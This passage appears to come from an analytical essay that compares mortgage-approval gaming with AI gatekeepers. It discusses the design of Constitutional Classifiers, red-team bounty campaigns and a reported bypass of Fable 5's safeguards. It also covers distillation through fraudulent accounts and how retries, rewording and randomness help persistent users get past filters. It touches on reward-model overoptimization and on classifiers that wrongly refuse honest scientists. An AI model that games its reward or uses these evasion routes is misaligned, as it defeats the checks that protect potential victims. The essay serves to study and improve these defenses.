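Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter's refusals fall mostly on honest users. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 0.05 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would refuse nine or ten harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of its refusals would be mistakes.

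Developers can set the cut-off by running the classifier on ordinary conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) mostly chose cut-offs that refused 0.1 percent of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Estimating how much harm a classifier misses takes more work, because people have to try to defeat it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its best-known filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content is allowed, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. The system had an input classifier and an output classifier, and people spent thousands of hours trying to defeat it. It added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

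Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. This was harder to defeat but cost about 50 percent more. They then split the work into two stages, with a cheap classifier screening everything and passing suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the better one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Relative to running the better classifier on everything, the cost was

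1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

Finally, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a small formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while generating text. Like FHA's TOTAL scorecard, the probe is a logit model. It takes almost no compute and forwarded only 5.5 percent of traffic, so relative compute fell to about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction they report.

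When the probe passes an exchange to the second classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. The two classifiers' mistakes were less similar than those of a pair of ordinary classifiers, so combining them helped more, as expected from the earlier calculation about correlated reward models. The system also averages the probe's score over neighboring words to keep a single odd word from stopping a harmless answer.

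The four designs compare as follows. The first row is the researchers' own rebuild of the 2025 design.

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | Test queries | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
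| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The large saving in computation is easy to believe. If the rebuilt system added about 23 percent to the computation needed to run the model, as the original did, the newest one adds less than 1 percent.

Anthropic compares the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the original's 0.38 percent, but the rebuilt 2025 design had already reached 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The probe version also refused slightly more than the two designs before it, though the three ran at different times and on different traffic.

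### How strong the test results are

The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for bounties of up to $35,000. A method counted as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one such method, after 30 hours of work. No method worked on all eight questions.

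The newest system failed about a quarter as often per query as the rebuilt 2025 design, but that rate is based on a single failure. If the two systems were equally weak and the failures independent, the newest would still have had at most one of the 14 failures about 15 percent of the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives better evidence. Together they failed 8 times in 993,000 queries, while the rebuilt design failed 13 times in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that favorable to the newer designs less than 5 percent of the time. The comparison is less exact because the rewards and half of the questions also changed between campaigns.

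A bounty program can also miss weaknesses. Expert testers outside the program found methods that worked on every question against the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Some failures found during development were ordinary bugs in the software around the classifier, which a more accurate classifier would not have fixed.

### A release that waited for better filters

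On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The six-week delay in that headline was a separate postponement of the next model's training, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

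The pause is consistent with the good test results, because the accuracy a filter needs depends on the model behind it. Roughly,

expected harm = harmful attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

If a new model makes each successful attack ten times as damaging, the filter must let through a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same. A developer could achieve this by tightening the cut-off, but more honest users would be refused. Improving the classifier avoids those extra refusals but takes time.

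### Judging a whole conversation

Even a better classifier judges each attempt as if it were the first, unless the developer gives it some history. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. After each answer, Anthropic's software prompts Claude to assess the safety of the entire conversation. Claude reports whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a short assessment.

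With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures exclude harm that both missed. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and says it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

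A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would be far too high for blocking. It would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, compared with 500 at a rate of 0.05 percent. A 1 percent rate is more tolerable when the classifier only selects what to review afterward, which is how Fannie Mae planned to use its model of misreported income.

Conversation history helps a classifier because weak signs of harm can add up. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of message is three times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. One such message raises the chance that a conversation is harmful to only 0.03 percent. Five independent ones multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the chance to 2.4 percent.

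Treating repeated messages as independent evidence can harm honest users. A biology teacher might ask how a vaccine works, get a wrongful refusal and reword the question four times. Her five messages are nearly the same piece of evidence, so together they should raise the odds by little more than a factor of three. A system that multiplied the factors for all five would put the odds about 81 times too high. A good assessment of the whole conversation could instead clear her, if her later wording makes an innocent purpose obvious.

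This defense assumes only that the same person wrote all the messages in a conversation, and it covers only that conversation. To recognize a persistent user across several conversations, the developer has to keep records by account.

### Limits and penalties per account

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, allows the company to warn users it suspects of violations, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. If a developer closed each account after k refused requests, and an account cost c to open, each refused attempt would cost the user c/k. The developer could raise that cost by lowering k, or by raising c with identity checks and deposits.

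This assumes that a new account is expensive or hard to get, which is also a weakness in the registries of agent skills. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that rival companies use to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99 percent. Copying a model takes an enormous number of answers, so a limit on volume hinders it much more than it hinders someone who needs a single harmful answer.

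The burden on honest users depends on what they ask about. Suppose a developer reviews every account with three or more refusals in a month. A typical user who sends 1,000 requests, each with a 0.05 percent chance of a wrongful refusal, has a 1.4 percent chance of a review. A biologist who sends only 200 requests, each with a 1 percent chance of a wrongful refusal, has a 32 percent chance. If she rewords each refused question once and the filter refuses it again, two such questions are enough to trigger a review, and her chance rises to 59 percent.

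The figures are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues did find that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. So the refusal rate can be low on average but high among scientists. Counting refused questions instead of refused messages would at least stop an honest rewording from counting twice. Starting with a human review, or a warning like the one Fannie Mae gives about repeated submissions, would also do less damage than closing the account.

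### Refusals that reveal less

A detailed refusal helps honest users clarify their requests but also shows dishonest users what to change. A plain yes or no reveals less, though in the mortgage example eight such answers were enough to find the minimum income a borrower needed.

Developers can go further and hide the intervention. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 for requests about building competing frontier models, limiting the quality of Claude's help without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the announcement of this policy from the model card, the document that accompanied the release. When the filter blocked a cybersecurity request, however, Anthropic told the user that it had redirected the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

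Ready, a software developer, objected that an honest programmer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Ready argued that because many small companies now train their own models, it is hard to see from outside where the restriction begins. Anthropic put the share of affected developers at 0.03 percent, but the objection is still strong, because the uncertainty affects everyone who gets a bad answer near that boundary, including people whose requests didn't trigger the restriction.

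Hiding refusals doesn't require knowing who the submitter is, but it assumes that the submitter can't easily judge the answer. An expert may notice that the help has become worse and try again, while a beginner may believe the answer. An honest user also loses the chance to rephrase, since she doesn't know that she was refused. Visible refusals with a general reason seem better for ordinary use. They reveal some information, but the developer can partly compensate by monitoring the conversation and the account.

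### Retraining after a failure

A developer that learns of a successful method can train the classifier to block it. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the U.S. government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended both models. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases.

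Retraining works regardless of who submits the queries, so false accounts do not defeat it. It depends on the developer learning of failures, and on repairs taking less time and fewer resources than finding new failures. Anthropic opened a program for security researchers to report weaknesses in Fable 5, which helps it learn of failures. The 99 percent figure applies to the method Amazon found and is little evidence about methods nobody has reported.

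Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier, introduced as a repair, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An honest user whose question worked in early June could get a refusal in July, and rewording it might not help if the classifier had become more sensitive to the whole subject. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes.

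### Whether randomness helps

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that making a filter less predictable can help persistent users. If the filter makes a new random choice each time, then by the repeated-trial formula, a harmful request is more likely to get through at least once the more often the user sends it. Repeating the request gains the user nothing if the developer makes the random choice once and keeps it.

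The harm from randomness depends on which requests get inconsistent decisions. The next table gives the share of harmful requests that a filter refuses on every attempt. In all three cases, it refuses 95 percent of them on the first attempt. In the third column, the filter has a 95 percent chance of refusing each request on any attempt. In the last column, it always refuses 90 percent of requests and has a 50 percent chance of refusing each of the rest on any attempt.

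| Identical attempts | Choice made once | New choice each time, all requests alike | New choice each time, one in ten undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 90.3% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 90.0% |

Randomness in a filter's decisions does the most damage when every harmful request has some chance of passing. If the filter gives most harmful requests the same result every time, resubmitting helps only with the rest.

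Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomized smoothing, a defense for image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less reliable than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per vote.

The argument concerns a submitter who resends the same query to a filter that makes a new random choice each time. A developer can keep some randomness and avoid the problem by tying the choice to the query, so that identical text always gets the same answer. This protects only against exact repeats, because a reworded query gets a new choice. It also means that an honest user whose question was wrongly refused gains nothing by resending it unchanged, but may succeed by rephrasing it.

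Tying the random choice to the user also protects against rewording, since each person faces one fixed version of the filter. The protection then depends on holding each person to one account, because every additional account brings another random choice. This method is also somewhat unfair, because the filter might refuse a question every time the biology teacher asks it but allow it from her colleague.

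Randomness can also help against a submitter who learns from the answers. If each answer in the loan officer's eight-step income search had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all eight would be right only 43 percent of the time. She could repeat submissions to check the answers, so noise would lengthen the search without preventing it. Lucas and colleagues accept that earlier research found randomness helpful against some attacks that rely on many queries, and they direct their advice mainly at defenses whose workings the attacker knows.

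Fixing the random choice can reduce accuracy even there. One of the three image defenses studied classified 88 percent of attacked pictures correctly in its random form, but only 67 percent with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83 percent, and using three restored the full 88 percent. A small fixed set of choices may therefore keep most of the benefit of randomness while limiting how many new chances a repeated request gets.

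None of these experiments involved a language model's safety classifier. A language model can write a different answer each time it receives the same request, so a classifier that checks the output or the whole exchange may reach a different verdict even if the classifier itself is deterministic. To remove that variation, a developer would also have to make the model's text generation deterministic, or take earlier refusals into account when the same request is resubmitted.

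## What the cases share and where they differ

A user who rewords a refused request and a loan officer who changes an income figure are both trying to reverse a rejection. But the user can rewrite the whole submission, while the officer can change only a few fields, and the possible harms are very different. The table compares the cases on seven such properties.

| | American mortgage software | European bank | Reward models | Leaderboards and registries | Safety classifiers |
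|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the submitter can edit | Typed fields such as income, assets and debts | The same, but added income needs a document | The whole answer | The whole entry | The whole request |
| What each answer reveals | Accept or refer | A rating from 1 to 24 | An exact score | A score, or pass/fail | Usually answered or refused |
| Cost of an attempt | Minutes of typing | Often under a minute | A little computing | A new entry, sometimes with a limit | Seconds, plus some risk to the account |
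| Are failed attempts kept? | Sometimes, but not in the loan file | Yes, in an archive that staff rarely read | Yes, if the developer logs them | By the operator; the public seldom sees them | Within a conversation; beyond it, only with account records |
| Independent check | Pay slips and bank records, then repayment | The same | Exact for some math; otherwise new human judgments | New questions or votes | Expert review; some harm may stay hidden |
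| Who bears the loss | FHA, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, sometimes the lender | The bank, not the officer | The developer and its users | People who trust the ranking | Possible victims anywhere |
| Harm from one false acceptance | Part of one mortgage | Part of a loan averaging €13,700 | Usually one poor answer | One overrated model or useless skill | From nothing to a catastrophe |

### Which properties go with damage

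The best evidence is about information the submitter can change without proof. At the European bank, reductions in recorded debts or costs were associated with more defaults, but increases in recorded income, which required a document, were not clearly associated with more defaults. The officers, software and bonus scheme were the same for both kinds of change, so the need for proof is probably one reason for the difference.

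Rewarding each approval is also associated with damage. In Agarwal and Ben-David's experiment, paying loan officers by volume raised defaults, and the bank's model for predicting default lost its predictive power. The bank bore the losses under both pay schemes, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone else bears them. Shielding submitters from losses is plausibly harmful, but damage can also occur when they bear much of it, as when a developer overoptimizes against its own reward model.

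An independent check helps where one exists. On the math problems described earlier, an exact check would have done far better than the average of five reward models.

The evidence on the other properties is weaker. Simulations of the Ladder suggest that revealing less in each answer limits false gains, but no study here compares two versions of a real gatekeeper that differ only in how much they reveal. Making attempts easy should encourage weak submissions, as in the model of conference reviewing. At the European bank, quick retries were associated with more defaults, though probably because the officers had not stopped to check any documents.

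Keeping a record of failed attempts doesn't help if nobody reads it, as happened at the bank. The attempts did predict default, so a reviewer could have used them, but nobody has measured how much damage such a review would prevent. The harm from one false acceptance, by contrast, affects how many mistakes a gatekeeper can tolerate, not how often they happen.

### A rule designed for people who adapt

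Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model, using the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children whose parents own many books tend to succeed, so the school could use the number of books as a predictor. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy them and leave them unread in the attic.

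The model works in three steps:

1. The gatekeeper publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (yes) or −1 (no) for any set of features x.
2. Each person can change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). They choose the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible.
3. The gatekeeper applies the rule to the changed features. It is right if the answer matches the one that the original features deserved.

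Going from a no (−1) to a yes (+1) is worth 2, so people change their features only if they can get a yes for less than 2. The gatekeeper should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after people respond, which may not be the one that fits the original data best.

How hard it is to find that rule depends on the cost of changing features. If the cost is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones, as with buying books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and inaccurate estimates of the spammers' costs.

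The model assumes that people know the rule, but Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), points out that they seldom know all of it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) adds that people sometimes put effort into changing a feature in the wrong direction.

Resubmitting reveals much of what a submitter doesn't know about the rule, as in the loan officer's eight-step income search. Hardt and colleagues likewise argue that secrecy is not a robust defense, because outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) adds that secrecy gives insiders an advantage over everyone else.

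### Who pays for a higher cut-off

The simplest defense is to raise the cut-off by as many points as applicants are willing to add to their scores. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Each is willing to raise their measured score by up to 10 points to get approved, but doing so doesn't make them better qualified.

With a cut-off of 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more passes, including 100 unqualified people. If the gatekeeper raises the cut-off to 60, only people with a true score of 50 or more can reach it. Exactly the 500 qualified applicants then pass, provided everyone between 50 and 60 inflates their score.

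Suppose instead that 30 percent of applicants never do this, because they are honest or don't know the rule. The results are then:

| Cut-off | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people refused | Average climb for a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 0 | 0 points |
| 55 | 35 | 15 | 0.25 points |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 1 point |

A cut-off of 60 wrongly refuses the 30 people who were good enough and did not change their scores, but the gatekeeper still makes fewer mistakes in total, 30 instead of 70. If more than half of the applicants did not change their scores, raising the cut-off would increase the total.

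A higher cut-off at the European bank would probably have affected mostly customers whose figures nobody had improved, since few of the applications that failed at first ever passed.

The last column of the table shows what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. This is the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they bear it. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a gatekeeper can be more accurate than the ordinary cut-off allows only by increasing this burden. They recommend considering cut-offs between the ordinary one and the most accurate one, depending on how much each kind of harm matters.

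The burden can also be unequal. If members of one group can raise their scores by only 4 points, qualified members with true scores below 56 cannot reach 60, while equally qualified people in a richer group can. Milli and colleagues find that making the rule more robust can widen such gaps, and illustrate this with credit-score data.

A gradual rule can reduce people's incentive to raise their scores. Suppose the chance of a yes rises steadily from zero at a score of 45 to 100 percent at 55, so each extra point adds 10 percentage points. A certain yes is worth the effort of raising a score by 10 points, so each extra point is worth exactly the effort it takes, and nobody gains by raising their score. On average the rule accepts 12.5 unqualified people and refuses 12.5 qualified ones, for a total of 25 mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a general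 result of this kind by Braverman and Garg, who found that randomness can improve accuracy when there is one feature.

The gatekeeper would have to make one random draw per person and keep the result so that repeated attempts bring no new chances, as with a randomized safety filter.

### Gaming and real improvement

So far, moving has changed the score and nothing else. But someone who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan is also a better risk. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by cause and effect. A response to the rule is an improvement if it raises the true outcome, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. For a rule f, the improvement is

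I(f) = average true outcome after people respond − average true outcome before

Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that hires programmers partly on their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers just happen to contribute more, an applicant can add contributions without gaining any skill. The company would see the same correlation in both cases, so it has to know whether contributing improves skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering such causal relationships.

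*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) explains that rules based on causal features can stay accurate after people adapt, because changing such a feature also changes the outcome.

The advice to use causal features helps less with mortgages than it seems to. Income affects whether a borrower can repay, but the software reads a number that somebody typed, and that number can be changed without changing the income. A rule that uses causal features therefore still needs a way to verify them.

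The definition also leaves out corrections. If a processor fixes a typing error, the prediction changes but the borrower doesn't, so the definition, read literally, counts the fix as gaming. The model assumes that the gatekeeper has accurate data on people's original features, so there is nothing to correct. A useful account of resubmission needs corrections as a third category.

Even gaming does not always harm the gatekeeper. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that if a qualified person manipulates their features and passes, the decision is still correct. Gaming reduces accuracy only when unqualified people get through.

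Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a rule can make improvement the better choice. In their example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 1 point to each score, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 1.5 points to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If both count equally, an hour of studying raises the grade by 1 point and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 0.75, so studying is best.

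Now suppose cheating and copying each add 3 points an hour. Half an hour of each adds 1.5 points to both scores, which raises the grade more than an hour of studying, however the teacher weights the scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, no reasonable rule will get people to make a real effort if switching that effort to gaming would raise their features, and that a simple weighted sum is enough otherwise.

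Repeated evaluation can make improvement more attractive because its benefits last. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), people move up and down through a series of levels. If improvement costs c⁺ per unit and gaming costs c⁻, people never choose improvement when

(1 − βγ) × c⁺ > c⁻

Here β measures how much people care about the future, and γ measures how much of an improvement they keep. Both are below 1. If both are 0.9, improvement that costs 3 has an effective cost of only 0.57, so it can compete with gaming that costs 1, which it couldn't do in a single evaluation. This means some rule can encourage improvement, though not every rule will. The effect helps a borrower who builds up savings for her next three loan applications, but not a broker who will never see her again.

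### Passing gates one at a time

Several gates are not always safer than one, because an applicant can change her finances between checks. Suppose a lender wants borrowers with no credit card debt and $5,000 in savings, and it checks debts in March and savings in May. A borrower who has $5,000 in savings and owes $5,000 on her card can use the savings to pay off the card before the March check, then borrow $5,000 on the card and put it in savings before the May check. She passes both checks without ever meeting both conditions at once.

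*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a zig-zag strategy. In its numerical example, a person starts with two features, a and b, both equal to zero. The first test requires 4b − 3a ≥ 1 and the second requires a ≥ 1. The effort needed for a change is the straight-line distance moved.

The shortest move that passes both tests at once is to a = 1 and b = 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, the person can raise b to 0.25 to pass the first, then raise a to 1 to pass the second, for a total distance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The person would then fail the first test if they took it again, because 4b − 3a has fallen to −2.

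The saving is small here but can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the tests require a/300 + b ≥ 1 and a/300 − b ≥ 1. Passing both at once requires a to be at least 300, while passing them in turn only requires moving b from 0 to 1 and then to −1, a total distance of 3.

Cohen and colleagues prove that zig-zagging has no advantage if a higher value never hurts on any test and the cost depends only on the distance moved. In their example, raising *a* hurts on the first test, so the result does not apply. In the loan example, higher savings and lower debt never hurt, but the borrower can use savings to pay down debt or borrow to add to savings, so the cost does not depend only on the distance moved.

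Cohen and colleagues recommend making every test stricter by τ when people can move a total distance of τ. Under mild conditions on the tests, no unqualified person can then pass, and no other set of linear tests with that property accepts more qualified people. As with the higher cut-off above, the drawback is that qualified people near the limit must also move. Giving these tests in turn can be better than giving them together because it makes passing easier for qualified people too.

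A gatekeeper can sometimes avoid the problem by checking the final version against every test at once. A mortgage lender does this when it resubmits the loan with all its final, verified figures. A safety classifier that reads a request and its answer together addresses a related problem.

### The argument from mortgages to AI

One can state the argument from the mortgage cases as follows:

1. A gatekeeper decides by a proxy score.
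2. The submitter gains from a yes and can cheaply change the submission and try again.
3. Some changes raise the score without raising the quality behind it.
4. The submitter keeps whatever passes.
5. Cases that pass after many attempts are therefore worse, on average, than other cases with the same final score.
6. AI gatekeepers work in the same way, so repeated attempts should weaken them too.

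The gatekeeper in every case uses a proxy score, except where an exact check replaces it. Repeated attempts are easy with reward models and safety classifiers, but less so with a leaderboard that limits entries. Experiments have shown that some changes raise a reward model's score without raising quality, and submitters tend to keep what passes.

The conclusion about many attempts also depends on a further premise, that gaming is common enough to outweigh correction. If most changes were corrections, cases with many attempts could be as good as the others or better. Berg and colleagues provide evidence for this premise at the European bank, but only near the cut-off.

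Best-of-n sampling is a clear exception, because the number of attempts doesn't change what a given score means if the answers are independent draws from one model. An answer that scores 5 has the same expected quality whether it was the only draw or the best of 1,000, though a larger n makes very high scores more common. The number of attempts is informative when someone resubmits the same case to a noisy gatekeeper, because each earlier failure is evidence against the case. It can also be informative when the submitter uses the gatekeeper's answers to decide what to change, as in threshold search and reinforcement learning.

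The final step therefore holds in a weaker form. Repeated attempts can damage an AI gatekeeper, but the attempt count that predicted default at the bank will not always be a useful warning. The AI experiments support the general conclusion directly, so it doesn't depend on the comparison with mortgages. The bank's records add evidence from real decisions that lost money, but the size of the effect does not carry over to AI gatekeepers.

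### AI evaluators are retrained

A developer can collect new examples and retrain a reward model or classifier within days or weeks, which might make any weakness temporary. Podimata describes research on this kind of repeated updating, in which the gatekeeper publishes a new rule each round and people respond to it. Researchers compare the gatekeeper's total errors with those it would have made by using the best single rule throughout, accounting for how people would have responded to that rule.

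Gaming can even help the gatekeeper learn which features affect the outcome. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who does not know this at first. If people raise a feature and their outcomes don't improve, the decision-maker learns that the feature was only a proxy.

Fannie Mae and FHA also updated their systems, but they had to wait years for loans to default, whereas an AI developer can collect new human comparisons and retrain much sooner. Even so, a safety classifier's developer may never hear about a successful attack, and four rounds of retraining did not eliminate overoptimization in reward models. Retraining also comes too late to prevent the first false acceptance, which matters most when a single one can do great harm.

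### A text is itself the thing judged

A false income on a mortgage application differs from the one on the pay slip, but an AI model's answer has no such original to compare it with. The evaluator reads the whole answer, so a rewritten answer that scores higher may just be better.

This is the most serious objection to the comparison, and it is partly right. If the goal is to write stories that a site's visitors like, learning what they like is an improvement by definition. Nobody can check such a story against a document the way an insurer can check a loan file.

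But many texts make claims about something outside themselves. A medical answer can be wrong about a drug, and a program can fail when somebody runs it. The evaluator reads the answer but can't observe the drug's effects. Miller and colleagues define gaming as raising the prediction without improving the outcome, which doesn't require a false record. The medical answers in the rubric experiment fit this definition, and so does the payday balance in the Minnesota loan, if the allegations are true. Finding this kind of gaming in text, though, usually requires new judgments or tests, which take more work than looking up a pay slip.

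### Training algorithms do not lie

Comparing a loan officer who invents an income to a training algorithm may seem wrong, because the officer knows the income is false, while the algorithm only adjusts numbers to increase a score.

The comparison does not need intent, however, because best-of-n sampling picks out overrated answers whether or not anyone wants them.

Intent matters for blame and for some remedies. Fines under the False Claims Act may deter lenders but not a training algorithm. Warnings and signed certifications can influence the developer or a user, but the developer has to change the score or the training to change the algorithm's behavior. The lack of intent makes the AI case easier in one respect, because the algorithm has no reason to hide its failed attempts and the developer can log them all.

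### Falling house prices may explain most of the losses

Mortgage defaults rose for many reasons in the 2000s. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that the main cause was a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising, which would lead people to make risky loans even if nobody deceived them. They also point out that the financial firms selling these loans kept large stakes in them and suffered huge losses.

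Subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers, defaulted much more often if they were made in 2006 or 2007 than if they were made in 2003. *An IV Hazard Model of Loan Default* (Palmer, 2023) estimates how much of that difference was due to house prices. Falling prices might cause defaults, but defaults and bad lending might also push prices down. To separate these effects, Palmer used the fact that cities with large price swings in the 1980s, before subprime lending was common, tended to have large swings again in the 2000s.

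He finds that differences in exposure to falling prices explain about 60 percent of the differences in default between years. Changes in the kinds of loans and related changes in borrower quality explain another 30 percent. If the 2003 borrowers had faced the same prices as the 2006 borrowers, 17 percent of them would have defaulted each year instead of 8 percent.

The objection is strongest in an earlier version of the study, *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis* (Palmer, 2015), which concluded that any decline in unobserved borrower quality, for example from less accurate applications, had a "negligible" effect. The newer version replaces that claim with a more cautious one, treating changes in unobserved borrower quality as part of the 30 percent and citing research that links fraud to default.

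In *Ten Years of Evidence*, Griffin (2020) takes the opposite side. He cites a finding that 48.8 percent of the loans in mortgage securities without a government agency's guarantee had misreported information about the appraisal, a second mortgage or whether the owner would live in the house. He reports that house prices fell 32.5 percent in zip codes with a lot of fraud and 5.4 percent in those with little. Griffin acknowledges that most studies lack a strong way to establish causation. He also discloses that he owns a firm that consults on mortgage fraud and another that is a party to lawsuits against banks.

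None of these figures measures resubmission. Misreporting could be common even if few people resubmitted to find a figure that would pass. Palmer's percentages explain differences between years. If the same share of applications had been false every year, the false ones could have caused many defaults without contributing to those differences. Causes can also combine. A borrower whose income was overstated is more likely to struggle to pay, and a fall in prices then prevents her from selling the house to clear the debt.

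The objection is valid in that the size of the mortgage crisis does not measure the harm from repeated submissions. It does not affect the comparison at the European bank, where the loans had the same final rating and the rating did not use house prices. The loans in Bank of America's admissions date from 2009 to 2012, when most of the crash was already over, so they could not have caused it.
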